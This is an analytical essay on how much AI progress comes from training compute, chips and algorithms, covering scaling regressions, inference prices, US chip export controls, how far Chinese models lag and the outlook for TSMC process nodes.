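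Losses are comparable only on the same text, and they don't always rank models in the same order as tests of ability. For Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han trained small models with methods from different years. At 10^19 FLOP, the methods of the NeoX model gave a lower loss on one collection of text than those of the older GPT-2, but worse results on a set of ten benchmarks. Noise in the benchmark scores may explain the difference.

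### A regression on 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured ability directly. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and used their scores on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, corrected for guessing. They then fitted this equation:

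log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log10(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio score / (1 − score). They account for a model having more room to improve at 30% than at 90%. Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which raises a score of 30% to 49% but a score of 90% only to 95%. The period term measures the effect of methods that spread through the whole field, and the developer term measures the effect of what one company does better than others. The remainder includes everything specific to a single model.

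The best model in the data from the first period, which ended in September 2023, was Meta's Llama 2 70B, with a corrected score of 30.2%. The best in the last period was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, with 84.6%. The equation divides the improvement as follows:

| Source | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Methods shared across the field | +0.7 |
| The developer's own methods | +0.3 |
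| Specific to the model | −1.3 |
| Total (before rounding) | +2.5 |

Compute alone accounts for more than the whole improvement from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5. Mertens and colleagues also divided up each model's score, and attributed 77% of Llama 2's score and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute. From these shares, they conclude that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. In their data, compute at the frontier grew about 5,000-fold, while shared improvements in methods were worth only a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

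Across all 809 models, by contrast, compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores. This is partly because most of the models are adapted versions of a smaller number of base models, and Mertens and colleagues usually gave each version its base model's token count. Compute can't explain why two versions of one base model score differently when the data set lists the same compute for both. There are also real differences in how much companies get from their compute. A small developer would need about 60 operations to match what Microsoft's models got from one, and 2.3 to match DeepSeek's.

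Better methods matter most for small models. Among major developers, the compute of the smallest model to score at least 15% fell 50-fold. This overstates the reduction, because developers often train small models on the outputs of large ones and normally don't count the large model's compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with 3% of that model's compute.

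### Did frontier compute really grow 5,000-fold?

OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-4.5's size or how much data it was trained on. For 16 models with missing information, Mertens and colleagues used outside estimates from the website LifeArchitect.AI. Their figure for GPT-4.5 is about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4. If GPT-4.5 used no more compute than Grok 4, compute grew about 630-fold and contributed 2.2 to the log-odds instead of 2.9. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 models and still found that compute was the main source of frontier progress.

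Llama 2 is also a questionable starting point. GPT-4, released a few months earlier, used about 25 times as much compute by Epoch AI's estimate. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, compute rose only another 25-fold in over two years.

The estimate for shared methods is less unusual. The midpoints of the first and last periods are about 1.6 years apart, so a 7.5-fold gain amounts to 3.5-fold a year. Frontier training compute has grown 4.2-fold a year on Epoch AI's longer trend. At those rates, compute accounts for 53% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale (ln 4.2 ÷ (ln 4.2 + ln 3.5)), well below 80–90%.

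Mertens and colleagues' own results for large models also suggest a smaller role for compute. Among the 61 largest models from major developers, ten times the compute adds only 0.47 to the log-odds. At that rate, even a 5,000-fold increase would explain 1.7 of the 2.5, and the gain from shared methods would be about 50-fold instead of 7.5-fold. But 61 models is a small sample, and overestimating the compute used by the largest of them would make extra compute look less useful than it is.

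The choice of benchmark seems to matter less. On MATH Level 5, which consists of hard competition problems, compute's share at the frontier was 75% in the first period and 73% in the last, and shared methods improved 11-fold. A more important limitation is that the data end in March 2025 and leave out ten reasoning models, because their developers don't publish how much compute the models use while answering. Including those ten lowered the estimated share of frontier progress that came from training compute, though it remained the largest factor.

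### Algorithms that need more compute

Mertens and colleagues treat compute and algorithms as separate contributions, but Gundlach and colleagues found evidence that much of the gain from algorithms appears only when developers also use more compute. Gundlach's team started with Ho and colleagues' estimate of a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 and tried to identify the inventions behind it.

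First they removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time, such as its method of adjusting parameters or encoding token order, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. If the separate gains multiplied, a modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as the older LSTM design, but the measured gain was only 7.9 times. Published estimates for three things they didn't test (better data, mixture-of-experts designs and new ways of splitting text into tokens) bring the total gain to about 76 times, which leaves a factor of nearly 300 unexplained.

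Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. Reducible loss fell in proportion to compute^−0.093 for the transformers and compute^−0.067 for the LSTMs. With those exponents, the transformer's advantage in compute efficiency nearly doubles each time compute rises tenfold. The researchers extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023, and estimated that switching to transformers gave a 352-fold gain in compute efficiency at that scale.

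The other large gain came from dividing compute better between model and data. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most of any extra compute into a larger model, and Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing model size and data about equally. At 10^24 FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a model with 1.2 trillion parameters trained on only 140 billion tokens. The Chinchilla formula implies that a better split could reach the same loss with about one-eighteenth of the compute. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the reduction is only 3.7-fold.

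These two changes account for 88% of the total gain of about 3,360-fold, measured on a logarithmic scale, and everything else contributes a factor of 2.6. The share of the gain that depended on larger compute budgets is smaller than 88%, because the transformer already beat the LSTM on small budgets. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the same inventions give a total gain of about 20-fold at 10^16 FLOP. That is 37% of the full gain on a logarithmic scale, so the other 63% came from using the inventions with more compute.

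Algorithmic progress is tied to hardware because some new methods help more as compute grows. A researcher limited to 10^16 FLOP would have gained less from better algorithms than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law gives in a decade. Discovering new methods may also depend on compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that each rise in compute makes some new methods clearly better than the old ones, so researchers need less judgement to spot them. Forethought also thinks that Gundlach and colleagues gave too little weight to mixture-of-experts designs, which they counted as a constant factor of two. Two other studies found that the gain from these designs grows with compute, with one estimating 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP and the other 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP.

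### How far to trust the extrapolation

Epoch AI objects that Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments at up to about 10^18 FLOP and drew conclusions about models trained with five orders of magnitude more compute. Over that range, small errors in the exponents greatly change the estimated gain. If the gap between the transformer's exponent and the LSTM's were 25% smaller, the total gain would be 485-fold, and if it were 25% larger, 35,860-fold, even with the curves fixed to the measured losses at 10^16 FLOP. The two changes still supply most of the gain in both cases. Researchers have also put far more work into scaling transformers than LSTMs, so better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap.

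Another objection is that the experiments didn't vary the training data. Patel and Han did, by combining model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, the newer data cut the compute needed to reach a given benchmark score by a factor of 12, and the newer designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. These were small training runs, so better data is useful even without a huge one. It may help large models less, because a large model has enough capacity to learn from mediocre text as well.

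Despite the low figure for designs, research on them could still have been important. Patel and Han think it mainly helped by making larger training runs possible, for instance by keeping the calculations stable. If so, better designs and better chips each made the other more valuable.

After reviewing estimates of this kind, Epoch AI's Anson Ho guessed in February 2026 that better software, including data, reduces the compute needed for a given capability about tenfold a year. His 80% interval runs from twofold to 50-fold. At the tenfold rate, compute would account for 38% of the combined growth instead of 53%.

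### Hardware and algorithms in falling prices

The price of running a trained model is another way to compare hardware with algorithms. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) calculates what it cost to run models on several benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. Among the models that offered the best value, the price of a given score fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year.

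To separate the causes, they looked at open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Any company can run one for customers, so competition should keep its price close to its cost. Prices fell faster across all models than for open-weight ones, and they attributed the difference to shrinking profit margins. They then divided the fall in open-weight prices by the improvement in hardware to estimate the contribution of algorithms.

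| Annual fall in price | GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | AIME (competition mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking margins | 1.15-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Hardware | 1.43-fold | 1.43-fold |
| Algorithms | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Total | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |
| Hardware's share (logarithmic) | 21% | 15% |

*The Price of Progress* makes a small mistake in its hardware figure by treating Epoch AI's 30% annual gain in performance per dollar as a 30% fall in cost. The gain lowers cost by a factor of 1.3 a year, and using that factor reduces hardware's share to 16% and 11%.

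A larger problem is that this method understates hardware's contribution. The 30% trend is based on peak speed, so the method credits the savings from faster memory and larger groups of linked chips to algorithms. The uncertainty is wide in any case, with a 90% interval for algorithms on GPQA-Diamond of 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold a year.

A fixed level of performance gets cheaper over time, but the cost of running the top-scoring model on these benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year because newer models were larger and wrote longer chains of reasoning. Among the best-value models on GPQA-Diamond, scores at a fixed price rose only about half as fast as scores overall. Some of the progress therefore came from using more computation to answer each question, and estimates of training compute don't include that computation.

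### Compute for reinforcement learning

Reasoning models are the main challenge to the view that training compute determines capability. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so 18 months of gains came from further training. OpenAI also trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

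SemiAnalysis still credits those gains largely to compute, because OpenAI was rapidly increasing the amount of compute it used for reinforcement learning. That amount started out small, so it could grow many times over without adding much to total compute.

The chess experiments suggest that reinforcement learning is another method that helps more with larger compute budgets. Shen and colleagues trained models with 36 combinations of model size, initial training and reinforcement learning. For their model with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at large ones. A weak model rarely solves a puzzle, so there are few successes to reinforce. For the larger models, reinforcement learning made a correct first answer more likely but hardly changed the chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts. Initial training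 often raised that chance more for the same compute.

Researchers disagree about how much capability each extra unit of reinforcement-learning compute adds. The philosopher Toby Ord compared two charts that OpenAI published for o1. A hundredfold increase in the compute used for answering raised the model's score on a mathematics test from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement-learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the first gain would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, and that a better training method has since more than doubled the slope of the reinforcement-learning curve in smaller experiments.

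### Compute for experiments

Developers also use a lot of compute to find better methods. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how much of three companies' research compute went into the final training of released models.

| Company | Research compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
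| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never released. Experiments usually keep chips less busy than final runs do, so their share of the operations is probably smaller than their share of the money. Even so, cheaper computation lets a developer try more ideas on the same budget. Crediting the results to algorithms leaves out this contribution from chips.

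### What slower compute growth would do

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) built a model around this effect. They measure capability by time horizon, a metric from METR, which tests AI agents. An AI model's time horizon is how long people take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. Between 2019 and 2025, the longest time horizon of any model doubled every seven months.

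In the model, the time horizon depends on effective compute. Algorithms improve at a rate that depends on the compute available for experiments and on how hard new ideas have become to find. If compute for training and experiments grows at a steady rate, algorithmic efficiency eventually grows at a steady rate proportional to that of compute. The growth rate of the time horizon is then also proportional to that of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

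Whitfill and colleagues tested how training compute affects time horizon in two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models were trained with nearly the same methods but different amounts of compute. Ten times the training compute made the time horizon about 2.8 times as long, and a single slope fitted both families well. The largest models gained somewhat less than that slope predicts.

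In OpenAI's own projections, compute growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, the model forecasts that AI systems would reach a time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the same milestone would come seven years later than on the existing trend. OpenAI has since raised its spending plans, so the slowdown may start later than projected.

The result depends most on the assumption that compute for experiments, rather than researchers' labour, limits algorithmic progress. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving compute growth would still slow the time horizon's growth by about 45%, instead of 50%. But OpenAI's staff has grown only 1.6-fold a year, and AI systems could add research labour much faster. Epoch AI reports early signs that AI is speeding up programming at OpenAI. The share of working days on which contributors to OpenAI's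 Codex software completed very demanding pieces of code rose from about 2% to 8% in a year. If AI can find better methods without much more compute, progress could continue even if chips stopped improving.

### Combining the two shares

Multiplying chips' share of compute growth by compute's share of capability growth gives a rough estimate of chips' contribution to capability growth. This is reasonable because the scaling law depends only on the total number of operations, so doubling compute with faster chips has the same effect as doubling it with more chips. The table uses the two earlier estimates of chips' share of compute growth, 27% with the same number of chips and about 40% with the same spending.

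| Basis for compute's share of capability growth | Compute's share | Chips' share, same number of chips | Chips' share, same spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues, frontier models | 85% | 23% | 34% |
| Compute grows 4.2-fold a year, algorithms 3.5-fold | 53% | 14% | 21% |
| Compute grows 4.2-fold a year, software tenfold | 38% | 10% | 15% |
| As in the second row, with 63% of the algorithmic gain credited to compute | 83% | 22% | 33% |

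The second row is the best supported for frontier models if algorithms count as a separate cause. The last row is only an illustration, because it applies Gundlach and colleagues' results for 2012 to 2023 to a more recent rate of progress. It still shows how much the share attributed to compute depends on whether the gains from algorithms would have appeared without larger training runs.

If they mostly wouldn't have, the first three rows are lower bounds. These estimates also leave out the experiments that cheaper chips made possible, the longer answers that faster memory made practical, and any extra spending that falling prices encouraged. But if developers would have responded to slower chips by buying more of them, the estimates are not lower bounds, because larger budgets would have replaced part of what better chips contributed.

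## What export controls on chips reveal

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips, and the machines used to make them, to China. The restrictions are a rough experiment on how much hardware matters. If better chips drive AI progress, Chinese developers should fall behind as American developers move to newer hardware. Yet in December 2026, the best Chinese open-weight model was only about three months behind the best publicly available American model.

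### What the rules restrict

The first rule restricted a chip if it met two conditions at once. The chip had to exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other devices, and its total processing performance (TPP) had to be at least 4,800. Del Sozzo and colleagues, whose MIT study of Nvidia's chips also covers the controls, give a formula that amounts to:

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bits per number

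The score uses the number format that gives the highest result and excludes any speedup from sparsity. An A100 scores about 5,000, just above the limit, and an H100 scores about 15,800.

Nvidia then launched the A800 and H800 for China. They were nearly the same chips with slower links, so they no longer met the first condition for restriction and could be sold legally with most of their arithmetic speed intact. A 2023 revision banned them too, and a 2024 rule added limits on high-bandwidth memory. By January 2025, one of the limits started at a TPP of 2,400. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, has a TPP of about 2,370, just below that limit.

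In December 2025, the US government agreed to let approved customers buy the H200 in return for 25% of the sales. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in one quarter and then stopped shipping them. At $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips. By comparison, OpenAI alone had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025.

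A Chinese company could also rent chips in another country. In November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to stop this by requiring a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It said these countries posed an "unacceptable risk of diversion", according to *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (2026). TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* adds that the rule makes it harder for data centres anywhere to rent AI chips to Chinese companies, and for Chinese chip designers to use TSMC.

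### A gap of 23.6-fold or 3.54-fold

Del Sozzo and colleagues compared Nvidia's B300, the fastest chip in their data, with the fastest chip Nvidia could legally sell to China under each set of rules. The TPP figures for the last two chips are calculated from the ratios in their paper.

| Chip | TPP | B300's lead |
|---|---|---|
| B300 | 56,000 | |
| H20 (legal under the January 2025 rules) | 2,370 | 23.6 |
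| H200 (approved in December 2025) | 15,800 | 3.54 |

The 2022 rule also left a 3.54-fold gap, because the H800 and H200 have essentially the same arithmetic circuits as the H100.

The B300's score is based on 4-bit arithmetic, which neither Hopper chip supports. At 8 bits, its lead shrinks to 15-fold over the H20 and 2.3-fold over the H200. The lead also shrinks when measured per dollar. Using the B300's 4-bit speed, Del Sozzo and colleagues put it at 5.16-fold over the H20 and 2.57-fold over the H200.

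TPP leaves out memory. The calculation also assumes that the controls work and that nobody outside their reach sells a comparable chip. The second assumption is doubtful, because Del Sozzo and colleagues describe the H200 as only marginally more powerful than Huawei's Ascend 910C. A Chinese developer who can get the 910C therefore faces a gap much closer to 3.54-fold than to 23.6-fold, whatever Nvidia is allowed to sell, though getting enough of the chips is difficult.

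### Making accelerators without the best equipment

TSMC prints the finest layers of its 5 nm and 3 nm chips with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Only the Dutch company ASML supplies EUV machines, and the Dutch government has kept them from China since 2019. Older machines, which use 193 nm light, can still produce fine features if the factory splits a layer's pattern across several masks and prints and etches the layer several times. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, reached 7 nm this way.

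The extra passes take time and reduce the yield. If a chip needs 40 more passes and each one ruins 1% of the dies, only 67% of the dies that would otherwise have worked survive (0.99 to the power of 40). Neither SMIC nor Huawei publishes its yields, so outside figures are guesses.

Chips made on older nodes also use more energy. Dally's 2.5-fold energy saving from 28 nm to 5 nm averages about 1.36-fold for each of the three steps. At that rate, a 7 nm chip would need about 1.8 times as much energy as a 3 nm chip for the same arithmetic.

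Export controls also apply to memory. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the rules generally allow exports of HBM2, an early version of high-bandwidth memory, and restrict everything newer. HBM2 sends about 2 billion bits per second through each connection, a quarter of the speed of the memory in Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so a chip limited to HBM2 would need four times as many memory stacks for the same bandwidth. Chinese companies already make HBM2 and planned to ship HBM3 in 2026.

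Huawei has turned to its own memory, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) reports that Huawei's next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, should arrive in early 2027 with 288 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 9.6 terabytes per second, 2.4 times that of the Ascend 950. On paper, the chip matches the memory size of Nvidia's GB300 and slightly exceeds its bandwidth, but it would arrive more than a year after the GB300 went on sale.

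Huawei makes up for slower chips by linking more of them. It sells supernodes, which are large groups of accelerators that work as one machine. Huawei says customers have installed more than 1,000 supernodes built with its 910C chip (TechNode, *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode*, 2026). At the usual 384 chips each, that is about 400,000 chips. Larger groups need faster links, so the next supernode will have optical connections close to the processors. Huawei says it can handle models with up to 10 trillion parameters (Li, *Huawei Connect 2026*, 2026).

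This approach needs many chips, and Huawei doesn't have enough. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite an estimate that Huawei's production capacity was 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 and will fall to 2.2% in 2027. According to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026), Huawei admitted in September 2026 that supply could not keep up with demand.

### How far the best Chinese models trail

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding, for each major open-weight model, the first publicly available closed model to match its score. The leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from Beijing's Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. Using its own index of capabilities, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since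 January 2026, slightly more than in October 2025 (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

Open-weight models are an imperfect proxy for Chinese ones. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, even though the controls don't restrict which chips Amazon can buy. Many American developers keep their best models closed, so we can infer little about hardware from China's lead in open models.

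Epoch AI's estimates of training compute give stronger support to the view that chips matter less than people claim.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI, open) | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 140.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (open) | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 |
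| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot, open) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |

Kimi K2.5 came out about half a year after GPT-5 and Grok 4. It came within two points of GPT-5 with about an eleventh of the compute, and slightly beat Grok 4 with less than an eightieth. Even if better software cuts the compute needed tenfold a year, half a year of progress would explain only a factor of about three. Epoch AI labels the compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, and the margins of error on the scores overlap, but the errors would have to be large to remove the whole difference.

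The index may also overstate Kimi K2.5's capability, because developers who follow others know which tests matter and can prepare for them. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found open models 4–6 months behind on public benchmarks but 8–10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

Even the direction of the trend is uncertain. That post found the smallest gap around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses a different index and puts the widest gap a month earlier, at 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3. It finds a gap of 2 to 3.5 months more recently. It matched V3 with Claude 3 Opus, while SemiAnalysis matched V3 with GPT-4o, which came out only seven months before V3.

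### The lag that a chip gap should cause

A lag of a few months sounds too short for a large hardware disadvantage, but the frontier moves quickly. With training compute growing 4.2-fold a year and algorithms improving 3.5-fold, effective compute at the frontier grows about 14.7-fold a year. A developer with the same methods but g times less compute should therefore trail by:

lag in years = ln g ÷ ln 14.7

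If better software is worth tenfold a year instead of 3.5-fold, 42 replaces 14.7.

| Compute disadvantage | Lag if algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year | Lag if software improves tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.54-fold | 5.6 months | 4.1 months |
| 10-fold | 10 months | 7 months |
| 23.6-fold | 14 months | 10 months |

The lag of three to four months is slightly below the prediction for a 3.54-fold disadvantage. The lag of eight to ten months on private benchmarks would fit a roughly tenfold disadvantage. Neither result shows that chips are unimportant, because when effective compute grows this fast, even a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute is less than a year behind.

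The formula assumes that the follower learns of each new method as soon as the leader does, and that both have the same number of chips. Chinese developers probably have far fewer chips, which should lengthen the lag, so the short lag on public benchmarks still needs explanation.

Better methods are one possibility. *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计* (吕, 2026) reports that Moonshot puts the scaling efficiency of Kimi K3, its July 2026 model, at about 2.5 times that of Kimi K2. A gain of that size would make up for training at 8 bits on H200s instead of B300s, if American developers had not also improved their methods. The controls may even have encouraged such work. DeepSeek reportedly trained on a few thousand H800s and reorganised its software around their slow links.

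### Chips that reached China anyway

Those H800s were legal when Nvidia sold them, so DeepSeek's success is weak evidence of what a developer could do without American chips. SemiAnalysis estimates that smugglers have brought hundreds of thousands of other chips into China (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). Companies have also rented chips abroad. TechSpot reports that Megaspeed built data centres in Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies.

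The clearest allegations concern Moonshot. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, said in a July 2026 post that the company had acquired servers with GB300s and used more of them in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) quotes the post and notes that Moonshot did not respond to a request for comment. In November, Bloomberg reported on financing documents for a deal to rent 32 servers with B300s in western China to Moonshot. Moonshot disputes the documents and says it has no business relationship with the servers' owner.

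Even a small leak can spoil the experiment, because a single training run doesn't need many chips. The 32 servers would hold 256 B300s. Using 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, these chips could do 4 × 10^24 operations in 100 days, two-thirds of Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Kimi K2.5.

Kimi K3 is larger, with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token. If Moonshot trained it on 30 trillion tokens, the run took about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, which would require about 1,200 B300s or 2,700 H200s for 100 days. If the final run took the same share of research compute as at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax (12% and 23%), the whole project, including experiments, would need 5,000 to 10,000 B300s for the same 100 days. That is still a small fraction of the number of chips SemiAnalysis estimates were smuggled.

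### Learning from American models

A developer can also benefit from a competitor's chips without access to them, by training on the outputs of the competitor's model (distillation). Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's model Fable on a large scale to build Kimi K3.

Moonshot has said that K3's gains came mainly from its own design, not from copying existing models. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) reports this statement and supports it by noting that American companies strengthened their defences against distillation after K3 came out, yet Moonshot still released the better K3.1 Pro in October.

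The argument is weaker than it looks because K3.1 Pro would have kept anything K3 had learned from Fable. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the two models share the same base, and the main change was substantially more compute for reinforcement learning. Still, a Chinese developer got a better model by using more compute, which supports the view that hardware matters.

### Where the shortage shows

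Chinese developers behave as though chips are important. Bloomberg estimates that the rent in the disputed deal was about four and a half times the American rate. If the documents are genuine, someone agreed to that price for chips that the customer could not legally buy. Moonshot is also reportedly seeking more Blackwell chips for Kimi K4, a significantly larger model (Chen, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*).

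In July 2026, days after launching K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because it lacked the compute to serve them (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). 佘 observes that from late July until K3.1 Pro came out, Chinese developers released only smaller, cheaper models, while American companies launched a series of flagships.

A model can score well on benchmarks after one successful training run, but serving millions of users takes many chips every day. Measuring how far Chinese models lag on benchmarks therefore leaves out much of the harm the controls do to Chinese companies. If those companies also have less compute left for experiments, the damage to their models' capabilities could take years to appear.

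### Data that would decide

The most useful disclosure would be how many operations Chinese developers used to train their leading models, in what number format, on which types of chip, and where those chips were. Researchers could then use the developers' actual compute disadvantage instead of the legal gap of 3.54-fold or 23.6-fold. They would also need to know how much of the training data came from American models, and to compare the models on new, private tests.

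The November 2026 rule offers another test. If rented chips have kept the lag short, closing that route should lengthen the lag on private benchmarks over the next year or two, unless smuggling makes up for the loss. By the formula above, moving from a 3.54-fold disadvantage to a tenfold one would add three to five months to the lag. Huawei's new chips will arrive during the same period, making the rule's effect harder to isolate. A model trained entirely on Ascend chips, without outputs from American models, would be much better evidence of what a developer can do without the best factories.

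## How much further chips can improve

A developer without access to the best chips falls further behind only while those chips keep improving. Dally traced the 5,000-fold gain from the K20X to Blackwell to shorter number formats, larger instructions, better manufacturing, sparsity and a second die. Larger instructions can add little more. By his figures, fetching and decoding instructions takes about 11% of the energy in current GPUs, so a chip without this overhead would do only 12% more arithmetic per joule. Sparsity hardly helps training. Most further gains have to come from better transistors, even shorter number formats, and packages that hold more silicon.

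### Transistors after 3 nm

Nvidia's Rubin and Google's newest TPUs use TSMC's family of 3 nm processes. TSMC began volume production of its 2 nm process, N2, in 2025. TSMC names later nodes in angstroms, or tenths of a nanometre, so A16 is a 1.6 nm-class process. The table gives TSMC's own comparisons of its processes.

| Node | Compared with | Speed at the same power | Power at the same speed | Density |
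|---|---|---|---|---|
| N7 | N16 | up to 30% higher | 55% lower | × 3 (logic) |
| N3E | N5 | about 20% higher | over 30% lower | × 1.6 (logic) |
| N2P | N3E | 18% higher | 36% lower | × 1.2 (logic) |
| A16 | N2P | 8–10% higher | 15–20% lower | up to × 1.1 (whole chip) |
| A14 (2028) | N2 | up to 15% higher | up to 30% lower | over × 1.2 (logic) |
| A13 (2029) | A14 | | | × 1.06 |

A customer can take a new node's extra speed or its power saving, but not both in full. Logic density, the number of logic transistors per unit area, tripled between N16 and N7 but will rise only about 1.4-fold between N3E and A14, a step of two full nodes. Energy efficiency is improving faster than density. *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design* (Shilov, 2026) reports that A14 uses 23% less power than N2P, so moving a circuit from N3E to A14 would roughly halve its energy use (0.64 × 0.77 = 0.49).

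Real accelerators have gained less than such company figures suggest. A 55% power saving from N16 to N7 means 2.2 times as many operations per joule, but Dally attributes a factor of only 2.5 to all the nodes from 28 nm to 5 nm combined.

N2, TSMC's 2 nm process, is its first with gate-all-around transistors. A transistor's gate is a terminal that switches the current in a thin silicon channel. In the older FinFET design, the gate covers three sides of the channel, and some current leaks past it. In the new design, the channel is made of thin silicon sheets and the gate surrounds each one, which reduces leakage. Designers can also choose wider sheets for speed or narrower ones to save power. A 2 nm chip still isn't automatically faster, according to All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap*.

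A16 moves the power wires to the back of the wafer, a change called backside power delivery. Until now, TSMC's chips have carried power and signals in the same layers of wiring above the transistors. Separating them leaves more room for signals and reduces the voltage lost on the way to the transistors. VLSI Symposium's *2026 VLSI Technical Tipsheet* (2026) gave the fourth quarter of 2026 for mass production, but Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* reported a delay to 2027. IT之家's *台积电公布先进工艺路线图* (2026) describes A16 as essentially N2P with backside power, and says it takes extra design work and so far attracts only makers of AI chips. Nvidia is reportedly the first customer. Moving the power wires gives a one-off gain, though TSMC also plans to do it for the A14 generation, in a process called A12.

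Better printing equipment is also available. The smallest feature a lithography machine can print is proportional to the wavelength of its light divided by its numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect. Current EUV machines have an aperture of 0.33. "High-NA" machines use the same light but have an aperture of 0.55, so they can print features 40% smaller, and a factory could print in one pass some layers that now take several. But they expose only half the area at once, about 429 mm², and Nvidia's dies, which fill the existing limit, are too large for a single exposure of that size. TSMC intends to reach A12 and A13 in 2029 without high-NA machines, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Latest Roadmap* (2026), so adopting them could still improve its chips in the 2030s.

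### Memory cells that barely shrink

SRAM, the memory on the processor die, keeps data beside the arithmetic circuits. Each SRAM cell stores one bit, normally with six transistors. TSMC's densest cell takes up 0.021 µm² on its N5 process. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) reported the same size on N3E, and TSMC still uses a 0.021 µm² cell on N2. A14 will shrink the cell to below 0.017 µm², according to IT之家's *台积电将于IEDM2026首次公开A14工艺细节* (2026). That is a reduction of about a fifth in the eight years from N5 to A14.

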